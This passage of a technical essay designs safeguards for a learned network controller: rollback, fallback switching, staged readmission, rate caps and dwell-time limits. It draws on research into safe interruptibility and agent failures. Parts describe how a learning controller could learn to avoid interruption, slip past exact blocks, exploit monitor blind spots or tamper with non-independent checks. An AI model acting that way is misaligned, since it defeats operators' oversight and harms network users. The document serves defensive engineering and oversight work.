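The cycle can run 80 times a day, and each run causes 50 percent-minutes of harm, for a daily total of 4,000. Leaving the bad change in place all day would cause 7,200. Eighty successful rollbacks therefore prevent less than half of the harm, and they keep the controller suspended for 10 of every 18 minutes.

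### How often a restore would be enough

In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues estimated how often restoring an AI agent's earlier state would have prevented a failure. They examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several language-model agents work together, mostly to answer research questions. The language model Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field record of where the fault entered, how it spread and what could have stopped it.

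| Effect of restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault | Runs |
|---|---|
| Would have been enough | 35 |
| Would have replayed the fault, which lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule | 56 |
| Would not have reached the fault, which had spread to shared state | 4 |

The agents often responded to trouble without removing its cause. In 34 runs they retried or made a new plan, but this never fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the loop returned in a different form. In 68 runs, the agents had seen or written something that contradicted the error before the run failed, but they acted on it in only 7.

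These figures do not measure how often rollback works, because the sample contains only failures and leaves out runs that a restore or a new plan rescued. Wang and colleagues did not re-run the agents with a restore. They also did not measure whether human annotators would agree with Claude's judgements, but they compared Claude's account with existing human labels for 88 runs. The two placed the mistake within one step of each other in 59% of those runs, although the labels mark the decisive mistake and Claude looked for the earliest one. All the runs took place in sandboxes, and almost none changed an outside system. The study does show that a restore can leave many kinds of fault in place, including ones that a network controller could also have.

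### Breaking the loop

The simplest remedy is to lengthen the pause after each rollback. If the pause starts at 8 minutes and doubles each time, the controller makes the bad change 8 times in the first day instead of 80, and the harm falls from 4,000 percent-minutes to 400. This works best when the cause goes away during the pause, for example because engineers replace a faulty sensor.

False alarms lengthen the pause too. The trigger in the earlier example caused nearly three rollbacks a day, about half of them unjustified. At that rate, the pause would reach 17 hours within about four days. The system therefore has to shorten the pause again after a healthy period. That period should include the conditions that caused the trouble. If the bad change recurs only at the evening peak, resetting the pause after six healthy hours would restart the loop every evening.

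The verification wall can also block the proposal that caused the last rollback. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes such a block in software that labels stored data so that the right privacy rules apply. When a candidate rule fails its tests, the software blacklists it for a limited time.

The controller can easily get around an exact block, even by accident. With a block on moving 5% of the traffic from link 7 to link 12, for example, it might move 4.9% instead. Blocking any move that would load link 12 above 80% catches these variations but may also stop useful moves. Putting a time limit on the broader block reduces the number of useful moves it stops.

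Reverting the model helps if a recent update introduced the fault. The operator can test this by giving the older version the measurements recorded just before the harmful change. If the older version proposes the same change, the fault predates the update or lies in the measurements. If the controller retrains on its own logs, the operator should also stop the retraining, or the controller may learn the fault again from the same data.

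A language-model agent can also keep an account of the failure, as in AgentRewind. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) specify that the account should contain the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and the reason the last attempt failed. They leave out claims about the agent's current situation, because the restore makes them false. In the network, the agent would keep "link 12 loses data above 80% load" after a rollback, but not "link 12 now carries 9% of the traffic".

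An agent that remembers too little may repeat the failure, and one that draws too broad a lesson may never use link 12 again. In tests on three benchmarks, the method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also prove that their method's best possible result is at least as good as that of simpler methods, since those are special cases of it. The proof doesn't guarantee that the model running the method will choose well.

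Two features of the design would suit a network controller. The agent can only request a rollback, and a separate reviewer decides whether to carry it out. The system also allows only a fixed number of rollbacks, so the loop cannot continue indefinitely.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

While the learned controller is suspended, saved settings cannot respond to changes in demand. A fallback controller, such as a fixed rule that divides traffic according to each link's capacity, can keep adjusting the network until the learned one is ready.

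The computer scientist Lui Sha set out a general design for this, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation written under Sha, summarises it as switching between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slow but proven correct. The system runs the fast program and checks that its output is sorted. If the output is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program instead.

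A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because the correct command may be unknown. Simplex checks whether the command would leave the system in a state that the simple controller can still keep stable. It rejects any command that might leave the system outside those states and accepts the rest, giving them "the benefit of doubt". In Sha's example, the Boeing 777's sophisticated main flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

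The guarantee depends on engineers verifying that the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one always runs in time, and that it works despite every fault they have planned for. In the 40-link network, the simple controller would need its own machine, credentials and measurements. If both controllers relied on the same faulty sensor, switching between them might change nothing.

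In early versions of Simplex, the complex controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a rule for switching back and a way to retrain a neural controller while the fallback is in charge. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the controller takes action a in state s, and let R be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The fallback must take over whenever

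f(s, a) ∉ R

The condition for switching back is stricter, so that control doesn't pass rapidly between the AI controller and the fallback. One test system was a small simulated rover that steers around obstacles, with a fallback that brakes to a stop. At its top speed of 0.8 metres a second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. A 0.2-metre safety gap and 0.01 metres for blind spots between sensors bring the total to 0.41 metres. The fallback takes over if the next action would leave a rover at top speed closer than that to an obstacle, and it returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover can cover the extra 0.4 metres in five control steps, so the fallback cannot take over again for at least four steps.

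The distance rule tests whether the system is safe, not whether the controller has improved. This matters for the network because a faulty controller can return as soon as the fallback has repaired the damage. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) similarly allows a switch back once the system is safe and stable. Phan and colleagues' general formula for the distance rule also mistakenly uses the greatest distance to any state that would cause a switch, instead of the smallest.

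Under their other rule, the system simulates what the neural controller would do over the next T steps and returns control only if none of its actions would trigger the fallback again. They used this rule, with T set to 10, for a simulated artificial pancreas. The fallback there can only switch off the insulin pump. It can't remove insulin already given, so it has to take over before an overdose becomes unavoidable.

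The system checks every action after switching back to the controller, whichever rule it uses for switching, so switching back too early should not make it unsafe. This protection requires a complete view of the system's state and a reliable prediction of each action's effects. Both are harder to get for a network than for a rover, so a network would still need rollback for unpredicted harm.

Retraining made the rover's controller safer. From the same 1,000 starting points, the number of runs that would have needed the fallback fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the gain may be smaller on a new course.

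### Official requirements for fallbacks

Once the EU AI Act's (2024) rules for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 15 will require those systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so a fallback controller is accepted but not compulsory. Providers of systems that keep learning must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The high-risk category includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but it may not include a controller that only makes a network more efficient.

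The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries give more specific advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. It advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. It also advises them to maintain a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, and to update their emergency procedures with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

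The guidance is voluntary. Its advice on thresholds and failsafes covers switching away from the AI but not switching back to it. CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, so if the fallback is a person, the operator has to schedule regular practice.

### Readmitting the controller in stages

Meta's privacy software has a controller that decides how far its automatic tuning may continue. It moves between five states:

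| State | Condition |
|---|---|
| Observing | Gathering measurements |
| Maintaining | Tuning is working normally |
| Conserving | Improvements are slowing |
| Pausing | Quality is in doubt |
| Diagnosing | A fundamental problem has halted tuning |

As problems grow, the controller steps down from Maintaining to Conserving and then Pausing, and it can step back up when quality recovers. If a systemic fault repeats, the controller halts in the Diagnosing state and hands the problem to a person. A separate detector stops the tuning when it alternates between two versions of a prompt without improving either. Meta reports that this prevents thousands of wasted classifications each time.

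Evidence of recovery has to come from outside the model. In one case at Meta, tuning appeared to improve the software when engineers scored it against the model's own earlier labels, but scoring it against labels that people had reviewed showed that it had drifted away from the privacy policy.

Meta's controller governs tuning, and new rules pass further tests before they take effect, so waiting for a fault to repeat mainly costs computing time. In a live network each repetition harms customers, so a severe fault should lock the controller out the first time. For milder faults, the 40-link network could use these stages:

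| Stage | What the learned controller may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Respond to measurements recorded before the harmful change | It doesn't repeat the harmful proposal in 20 attempts |
| Shadow | Make proposals that the system records but never applies | 300 proposals in a row that a simulator predicts to be harmless |
| Trial | Move traffic among four links, under a lower cap | One full working day without an alarm |
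| Full control | Adjust all 40 links | None |
| Locked | Nothing | A person finds the cause and releases it |

Another rollback would return the learned controller to the replay stage, and a second rollback with the same cause within a week would lock it. The fallback controller runs everything that the learned controller is not running.

The shadow stage covers 300 proposals, which takes 5 hours at one proposal a minute. If 1% of the controller's proposals are harmful, the chance of detecting at least one in 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If 0.1% are harmful, a 95% chance of detection requires about 3,000 proposals, or 50 hours. Both calculations assume that the simulator recognises every harmful proposal and that harmful proposals occur independently.

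Shadow proposals never change the network, so the controller does not have to respond to the effects of its own actions. A controller that oscillates in live use could look steady at this stage, and the oscillation would appear only in the trial.

### How rollbacks affect learning

A controller that keeps learning while it runs can learn from rollbacks. If each rollback lowers its score, it may stop making useful changes when rollbacks are common. It may also learn which harmful changes the monitor misses.

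Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that earns 1 point for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting one indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers value the outdoor work more.

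They treat an interruption as a period in which a different policy chooses the agent's actions. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how it updates Q(s, a), its estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new state s′, two common learning methods move the estimate towards different targets:

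- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the best available action a′
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), taking the action a′ that actually followed

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If an interruption forces a poor action in s′, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the action that led there, but Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

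The proofs only describe what happens in the long run, and they require the agent to keep trying every action in every state forever, which no operator would allow on a live network. To leave room for this exploration, the system must also ignore some stop commands at random. An operator could not accept that in a safeguard, even though the probability of ignoring a command shrinks towards zero over time.

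Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, as not safely interruptible without modification. Networks often have several controllers, and interrupting one can change what the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a separate definition of safe interruptibility for that case.

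Rollback also differs from the interruptions in the proofs because it changes the system's state as well as the controller's actions. If the training data record the restored settings as the result of the controller's last change, even Q-learning will treat the rollback as part of the task.

Deleting the interrupted episodes is not a reliable solution because it hides the controller's mistakes and, as Orseau and Armstrong warn, is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Phan and colleagues studied a similar problem by training controllers to balance a simulated pendulum. In one version, the system replaced each unsafe action with a safe one and trained the controller only on the replacement. These controllers proposed unsafe actions in all 1,000 test runs. When training instead included the unsafe proposals with a large penalty, the controllers proposed no unsafe actions.

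Penalizing a controller for triggering the safeguard is safe only if acting safely is the only way to avoid the penalty. The pendulum controllers could not alter the check on their actions, but a network controller might be able to if the monitoring is not independent of the controller.

For the 40-link network, the operator could end each training episode at the alarm and base the penalty on independent measurements of delay and data loss. The penalty should reflect the harm the change would have done if it had stayed in place. A bad change that would have done 7,200 percent-minutes of harm over a day does only 50 when a rollback ends it after 10 minutes, and a controller trained on the smaller figure would learn that such changes do little harm.

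## Setting the cap on changes

A controller needs a limit on how fast it may change the network, whether it is returning to work after a rollback or has never failed. The operator has to decide what to count toward that limit before choosing a number.

### What to count

The framework of Lizos and colleagues counts proposals, but a proposal does no harm until the system commits it. Bilal and colleagues attach an execution budget to each level of an agent's autonomy. The 40-link network could have a tight limit on commits and a loose one on proposals. The limit on proposals would mainly warn staff when the controller starts behaving strangely.

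Limiting the number of commits is not enough if their size can vary, because one commit that moves all the traffic does more harm than ten that move 5% each. A step limit sets the largest change a single commit may make. Lizos and colleagues include a version of this among their fixed rules, flagging any policy that differs too much from the active one. The number of commits still needs a limit, since a controller can split a 20% move into four moves of 5%. With at most n commits, each moving at most s, the total moved is at most n × s.

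Very small steps can make harm harder to detect. If the harm is proportional to the traffic moved, a harmful 1% move takes 25 times as many measurements to detect as a harmful 5% move, by the inverse-square rule described earlier. Several harmful moves could go through before monitoring detects any of them.

The operator can also limit how many changes are under observation at once. With a limit of one, the system accepts a new change only after an independent monitor has confirmed the last one. This limit tightens automatically when monitoring slows down. If detection took 30 minutes instead of 8, a cap of 6 changes an hour could let through four changes in that time, but the limit on unconfirmed changes would still let through only one. However, a faulty monitor could confirm changes too quickly, so the network also needs a cap based on time.

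Finally, the network needs both a limit for each link and a limit on the total, and a commit has to satisfy both. If the only limit were six changes an hour on each of 40 links, the total could reach 240. Since each move involves two links, the controller could make 120 moves an hour, twice as many as it makes without a cap. A limit on the total alone would prevent this, but every move could then involve the same link.

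### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a cap is a token bucket, which works as follows:

1. The bucket holds at most b tokens. This number is the burst allowance.
2. Tokens arrive at a steady rate r until the bucket is full.
3. Each commit uses one token.
4. When less than one token remains, the system rejects proposals until the bucket has a whole token again.

In any window of length W, the controller can use the tokens already in the bucket, of which there are at most b, and those that arrive during the window, of which there are at most rW. It can therefore make at most

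b + rW

commits. For the 40-link network, take b = 1 and r = 6 an hour. The exposure window is 10 minutes, or a sixth of an hour, so at most 1 + 6 × 1/6 = 2 changes can pass. At 5% each, they move at most 10% of the traffic, compared with 50% without a cap. The formula is slightly cautious because it includes a commit at the very end of the window. Counted in the same way, the uncapped controller makes 11 changes, not 10.

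The table compares other settings. Its last column assumes that every change is bad and that the controller commits as fast as the bucket allows, up to its usual pace of one change a minute.

| Burst allowance | Rate per hour | Most changes in 10 minutes | Most traffic moved | Accumulated harm (percent-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 10% | 50 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 15% | 75 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 20% | 135 |
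| 6 | 6 | 7 | 35% | 225 |

Over a window this short, the burst allowance affects the worst case more than the long-run rate does. With a burst allowance of 6, the worst case is 225 percent-minutes, not far below the 275 without a cap, even though the cap limits the long-run rate to a tenth of the controller's usual pace.

The condition that Lizos and colleagues use has the same weakness, because a maximum per interval does not control the spacing within it. If it allowed six proposals an hour, all six could arrive in the first minute. A counter that resets on the hour is worse, because the controller could make six changes at 9:59 and six more at 10:00.

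A token bucket also fills while the controller is idle. After a suspension, it would be full when the operator has least reason to trust the controller, so it should start empty when the controller returns.

### A minimum gap between changes

If only one change is recent enough to have caused an alarm, the operator knows at once which change to revert. This requires commits to be at least one exposure window apart. In the 40-link network, a 10-minute gap allows 8 minutes to monitor and judge each change and 2 minutes for a rollback before the next commit.

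A token bucket alone does not guarantee this gap. With a burst allowance of 3, three changes can pass together, and an alarm 8 minutes later does not show which one caused the harm. With a burst allowance of 1, commits are at least 1/r apart, which is the required 10 minutes at 6 an hour but only 5 minutes at 12 an hour. The operator should set the gap as a separate rule, so that raising the rate or the burst allowance later doesn't remove it.

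A burst allowance above 1 is still useful with such a rule. If the limit is 3 changes an hour, a controller that has made no changes for a while can make a few 10 minutes apart instead of 20. Changes that belong together, such as moving traffic off a link and then switching the link off, can count as one commit if the system also reverts them together.

The gap between changes helps only with harm that appears before the next change. The Azure database fault of December 2025 took 58 hours to affect customers. In that time, a controller limited to 6 changes an hour could make 348 more.

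### Average dwell time

The time between changes also affects stability. Engineers can compare it with the measurement lag, as in the 5G experiment, and can also use control theory to work out how slow the changes need to be.

A system can become unstable by switching among configurations that are each stable alone. After a change, a disturbance may grow for a short time before it dies away. If the next change always comes while the disturbance is growing, it keeps building up, although the system would have settled in any one of the configurations. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), proved that the system as a whole stays stable if it switches slowly enough on average. They limit N, the number of changes between times t and T:

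N ≤ N₀ + (T − t)/τ

Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀ allows for occasional changes in quick succession. The token bucket uses the same formula, with N₀ as the burst allowance, 1/τ as the rate and T − t as the window, so it can enforce the condition directly.

The required τ depends on how quickly disturbances die away and how much a change can amplify them. Let V measure how far the system is from its normal operating point, much as energy measures how strongly a pendulum is swinging. Each configuration has its own V.

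- The decay rate a is how fast V falls while the configuration stays the same. At 0.2 per minute, V falls by about 18% each minute.
- The factor μ is the most that V can rise at a change. The physical state does not jump, but the new configuration's version of V may give the same state a value up to μ times as high.

The proof combines the two effects. Starting from time 0, after N changes and a time T,

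V(T) ≤ μ^N · e^(−aT) · V(0)

Replacing N with its limit, N₀ + T/τ, gives

V(T) ≤ μ^(N₀) · e^((ln μ/τ − a)T) · V(0)

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero if the exponent is negative, which requires

τ > ln μ / a

If μ is 4 and the decay rate is 0.2 per minute, τ must exceed 1.386/0.2 = 6.9 minutes, so the network can make up to 8.6 changes an hour. A cap of 6 an hour is within this limit. In each 10-minute cycle, a change multiplies V by at most 4 and the decay multiplies it by e^(−2), so V ends at no more than 54% of its earlier value. At 12 changes an hour, V could grow by up to 47% every 5 minutes. The network might still be stable at that rate, because the calculation assumes the worst possible rise at every change.

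The condition for τ does not include the burst allowance N₀, so the system eventually settles however large N₀ is. But a burst can first multiply V by μ^(N₀). If μ is 4, a burst of one multiplies V by 4, and a burst of six multiplies it by 4,096. V grows roughly with the square of the deviation, so a 4,096-fold increase in V means a deviation about 64 times the original. A real network would probably lose much of its traffic long before it settled.

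The guarantee holds for any sequence of changes that meets the limit, including one chosen to cause trouble. Hespanha and Morse extend it to nonlinear systems that have a suitable V, and show that in linear systems bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations. They also assume that every configuration settles at the same operating point. But in a network, different traffic shares usually produce different normal delays, so each change starts a new disturbance and V never quite reaches zero.

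Applying the result also requires a model good enough to calculate μ and a, and a learned controller may choose configurations that nobody has modelled. In that case engineers can measure how long the network takes to settle after test changes and allow several times as long between commits, which is a sensible precaution but not a proof.

### Switching only for a clear improvement

Hespanha and Morse also describe a way to obtain slow switching without a clock. A supervisor chooses among m controllers, each designed for a different model of the system, and scores each model by its recent prediction errors. It switches only when the current model's score is at least 1 + h times the best alternative's, where h is a margin the designer chooses. The resulting average dwell time is

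τ = ln(1 + h) / (2λm)

where 2λ is the rate at which old errors fade from the scores. With four controllers and errors that fade at 2% a minute, a dwell time of 6.9 minutes requires h to be about 0.74. The supervisor would then switch only when the best alternative had a score at least 43% lower.

A margin like this avoids pointless changes but allows a quick switch when the evidence is strong. However, it needs trustworthy scores and a short list of candidates, which a controller that can choose any traffic shares does not have. A token bucket needs only a clock and a count.

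### When a configuration is itself unstable

Dwell-time theory assumes that every configuration is stable by itself. A cap on changes cannot stabilize a system held in an unstable one. If V grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per minute, it rises 2.7-fold in 10 minutes and about 400-fold in an hour, however low the cap is. The system needs a rollback to leave that configuration.

Rollbacks must therefore be exempt from the minimum gap. Hespanha and Morse similarly note that in some nonlinear systems, keeping a bad controller in charge for a fixed dwell time lets the state grow without limit before the next switch.

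A rollback is itself a change of configuration, so it can raise V as well. Suppose the network spends 10 minutes in the unstable configuration and then returns to a good one. The two changes multiply V by up to 4 × 4 = 16, and the growth in between multiplies it by 2.7. At a decay rate of 0.2 per minute, the good configuration needs

(ln 16 + 1) / 0.2 = 18.9 minutes

to guarantee that V is back to its original level. The 8-minute pause after a rollback in the earlier example would be too short for this network. If the controller kept returning after 8 minutes and repeating the change, the disturbance could grow with every cycle, even though each rollback succeeded.

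### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS pushes the aircraft's nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It acts when the wings meet the air at a high angle, as happens near a stall. MCAS follows fixed rules, but its failure shows how a controller can do great harm in small steps.

Two of these aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 189 and 157 people. On both flights, false data from a single sensor activated MCAS. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, MCAS reset whenever the pilots used their electric trim switches and then released them, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whatever its position. The movements added up until the pilots could not counter them with the elevator, the control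 surface they normally use to raise or lower the nose.

MCAS limited the size of each step and left a short gap between steps, but it did not limit the number of steps or the total change. Worse, each time the pilots made a correction, MCAS could act again.

Boeing's revised MCAS software can activate only once each time the angle of attack is high. It can act again only after the angle has returned to a low value, and the trim switches no longer reset it. A separate limit stops its commands if the stabilizer passes a reference position, so the pilots can still control the aircraft with the elevator. MCAS also compares two sensors and ignores a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees.

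A cap based on time would have been a poor substitute for the limit of one activation, because even at one command a minute, MCAS would have kept pushing the nose down for as long as the sensor was wrong. But the one-activation limit still relies on the sensors to show when the period of high angle has ended. If faulty readings kept rising and falling, each rise could count as a new event, and only the limit on total movement would stop the commands from adding up. The FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests, but it approved the changes as a package, so its review does not show how much protection each one provides.

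The network also needs limits on both the rate of change and the total distance from a fixed reference state. With only a rate limit, a controller that moves 5% of the traffic every 10 minutes can move all of it in a little over three hours if nobody detects the harm. A limit on total distance would stop it much sooner. Neither a rollback nor a manual correction should refill the token bucket that limits the rate.

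### Algorithmic trading

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to limit how many times a trading algorithm can repeat a strategy. After a preset number of executions, the trading system must switch off automatically until a designated member of staff re-enables it. Unlike a token bucket, this allowance does not refill over time. Firms must also limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send, and must count each order towards these limits immediately.

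Under the regulation, firms choose the numbers themselves, but the European Commission calls for "cautious limits" on things like the number of orders and the number of markets when a firm introduces an algorithm. Each year, the firm must also test whether its systems and controls can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. This test matters because a cap has to keep working during a flood of messages, which is one of the things it is meant to stop.

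*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (European Commission, 2017) requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second, so a limit still applies if a firm's own cap fails. The routers in the 40-link network could similarly reject changes that come too often, even if the verification wall failed.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gives non-binding advice on these controls in *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). ESMA expects the limit on repeated executions to be a hard block that traders cannot override on their own or avoid by splitting an order. When an algorithm divides a large order into small ones, the firm should check the running total as well as each small order, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop, as Knight Capital's did in 2012. A check on the running total, made outside Knight's software, would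 probably have stopped the loop.

ESMA also expects firms to base their limits on quantitative data, to consider the risks of trading signals generated by AI, and to record how often each limit takes effect. But a firm may omit the limit on repeated executions if its strategies do not run for a preset number of repetitions and it justifies the omission in its annual self-assessment. A learned strategy that makes a fresh decision each time might qualify, although it can also get stuck in a loop.

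### Kubernetes

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software on many computers. Its autoscaler adjusts the number of copies of a program to match demand. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, every 15 seconds by default, the autoscaler multiplies the current number of copies by the ratio of measured load to target load. It leaves the number unchanged if the ratio is within 10% of 1.

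Operators can limit how many copies the autoscaler adds or removes in a given period, as a number or a percentage. In one example from the documentation, the autoscaler may remove 4 copies or 10% of them each minute, whichever is more. Going from 80 copies to 10 then takes 14 steps. The autoscaler removes 8 copies in each of the first two steps and gradually fewer after that, down to 4 at a time. With the default settings, it could remove all 70 copies at once.

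The main default protection against removing too many copies is a 5-minute stabilization window. The autoscaler uses the highest number of copies it has calculated in the last 5 minutes, so a brief dip in demand doesn't reduce the number. It can add copies without this delay, doubling the number every 15 seconds, which takes a program from 10 copies to 160 in less than a minute.

This difference makes sense for many services, because too many copies waste money while too few may leave customers without service. Kubernetes' *Configurable scale up/down velocity for HPA* (2019), the design proposal for these limits, includes a setting that lets the number of copies increase tenfold every minute but fall by only one every 10 minutes. The 40-link network could likewise have a stricter cap on switching links off than on switching them on.

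Two details of the autoscaler's design could defeat a cap. When an operator sets several limits, the autoscaler by default follows the one that allows the largest change, so adding a stricter limit has no effect unless the operator tells it to use the smallest. The autoscaler also keeps its record of recent changes in memory. According to the design proposal, a restart erases this record, after which the autoscaler may change the number of copies immediately. Its designers considered this acceptable because restarts should be rare. But a faulty learned controller might crash often, and each crash would reset its allowance of changes. In the network, the token count should therefore be kept in permanent storage that the controller can't write to.

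### Choosing the numbers

The three systems renew the controller's allowance in different ways.

| System | What it limits | What renews the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Revised MCAS | Activations | The aircraft returns to a low angle |
| EU trading rule | Repeated executions of a strategy | A designated person |
| Kubernetes | Copies added or removed | Time |

Time is the most convenient, but it lets an undetected fault continue slowly. The safest arrangement is to renew small allowances with time and to require a person's approval once the total change becomes large. For the 40-link network, the operator could choose the numbers as follows:

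1. Set the most harm to accept before a rollback finishes. Here the limit H is 10% of the traffic on the wrong links.
2. Measure the exposure window W in rehearsals and use the slowest result, here 10 minutes.
3. Choose a step limit s that is large enough for monitoring to detect a bad step within the window, here 5%.
4. Set the burst allowance b to 1 unless the controller has a proven need for more.
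5. Calculate the rate. Since s(b + rW) must not exceed H, the rate can be at most (H/s − b)/W = (10/5 − 1)/10 = 0.1 per minute, or 6 an hour.
6. Set the minimum gap equal to the exposure window, here 10 minutes.
7. Check that the average time between changes exceeds the dwell time needed for stability. Here 10 minutes is more than 6.9.
8. Limit the total distance from the fixed reference state.

The strictest of these conditions sets the rate. If the slowest rollback extended the window to 15 minutes, the rate would fall to 4 an hour. Halving the step limit to 2.5% would raise the rate allowed in step 5 to 18 an hour, but the stability condition would still limit the rate to 8.6 an hour, and the minimum gap would limit it to 6. Smaller steps would therefore reduce the harm without letting the controller act more often. With a step limit of 10%, the formula gives a rate of zero, because a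 single change could use up the whole allowance for harm.

Records of healthy operation can help with the last step. If a good controller has never moved more than 25% of the traffic away from the reference, a limit of 30% leaves some room. A controller that is consistently wrong would reach it with its sixth change, 50 minutes after the first. The full set of limits might then be:

| What the limit counts | Value | What renews the allowance |
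|---|---|---|
| Traffic moved by one commit | 5% | Not applicable |
| Commits on the whole network | 6 an hour, at least 10 minutes apart | Time |
| Commits that affect any one link | 2 an hour | Time |
| Commits not yet confirmed | 1 | The independent monitor |
| Distance from the reference state | 30% of traffic | A person |
| Proposals | 120 an hour | A person, after checking the controller |

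The verification wall should enforce all of these limits on the controller but none on the rollback software. Reversing one of its own changes counts as a commit for the controller, because otherwise the controller could switch back and forth without using up its allowance.

Engineers can test the cap on a laboratory copy by submitting a hundred proposals at once and restarting the controller halfway through. Only one change should get through. On the live network, they should record how many proposals the cap rejects. If it rejects almost none for months, the operator can probably lower it without losing much. With a cap of 6 changes an hour, a controller that keeps proposing one every minute will have nine in ten rejected, so the operator also needs to know how much the rejected changes would have helped.

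## What the cap costs when fast change is needed

Suppose a digger cuts a cable that carries ten of the network's 40 links. The cut strands 24% of the traffic, and the controller needs 12 changes to move it to working links, 2% at a time. The last change comes 11 minutes after the first at one change a minute, or 110 minutes after it with a 10-minute gap between changes.

Multiplying the stranded traffic by the minutes it waits gives 2 × (0 + 1 + … + 11) = 132 percent-minutes of harm without the gap and 1,320 with it. The cap therefore adds 1,188 percent-minutes to the harm from a cable cut. In the earlier worst case, it reduced the harm from a run of bad changes by 225 percent-minutes, from 275 to 50. On these figures, the cap is worthwhile only if such runs are more than five times as common as cable cuts. It prevents much more harm when monitoring misses the problem or a rollback fails,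 because the bad changes then continue for longer than 10 minutes.

Gradual changes in demand can also outrun the cap. With a step limit s of 5% and a rate r of 6 an hour, the controller can move at most sr = 30% of the traffic an hour. If the best division of traffic shifts by v an hour, and v is greater than sr, then after t hours the controller is behind by

(v − sr)t

When conditions shift faster than the cap allows, the controller's error grows for as long as the shift continues, however good its decisions are. With a cap of 30% an hour and a shift of 40% an hour, the controller falls behind by 10% every hour. If the shift stops after 45 minutes, the error has reached 7.5% and takes another 15 minutes to clear. The accumulated error over that hour is about 225 percent-minutes. Operators can compare the fastest sustained shift in their records with the cap, sr, which is the step limit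 s multiplied by the step rate r. Halving the step limit at the same rate also halves the speed the controller can follow.

### Route flap damping

Internet operators have decades of experience with a cap that often did more harm than good. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to send each other messages about which addresses they can reach and by what path. In the early 1990s, a single faulty line could make a route disappear and return repeatedly, and every core router had to process each resulting message. The load sometimes crashed routers, according to *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping* (Smith and Panigl, 2006), which gives the advice of RIPE, a forum of network operators.

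Engineers developed route flap damping in 1993 to make routers stop using routes that changed too often. A router keeps a penalty for each route it learns from each neighbour. By default on Cisco routers, a withdrawal adds 1,000 points, a change of path adds 500, and the penalty halves every 15 minutes. The router stops using the route when the penalty exceeds 2,000 and resumes when the penalty falls below 750, or after an hour at the latest. Three withdrawals two minutes apart bring the penalty to about 2,740, so the router stops using the route for 28 minutes. Like a token bucket, this method allows an occasional burst but limits the long-run rate.

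Route flap damping became a standard in 1998. One of its goals, stated in *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998), was to leave recovery times unchanged for routes that were generally well behaved. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that damping could miss this goal badly.

When a network withdraws a route, other routers don't immediately detect that the destination is unreachable. Each one switches to another path it has received, announces that path, and then finds that it is gone too. In one example, five routers are all connected to each other and a sixth is attached to one of them. After a single withdrawal, the sixth router receives three changes of path and then a withdrawal, which add up to almost 2,500 points (3 × 500 + 1,000). If the route returns a few minutes later, the sixth router ignores it for at least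 15 minutes.

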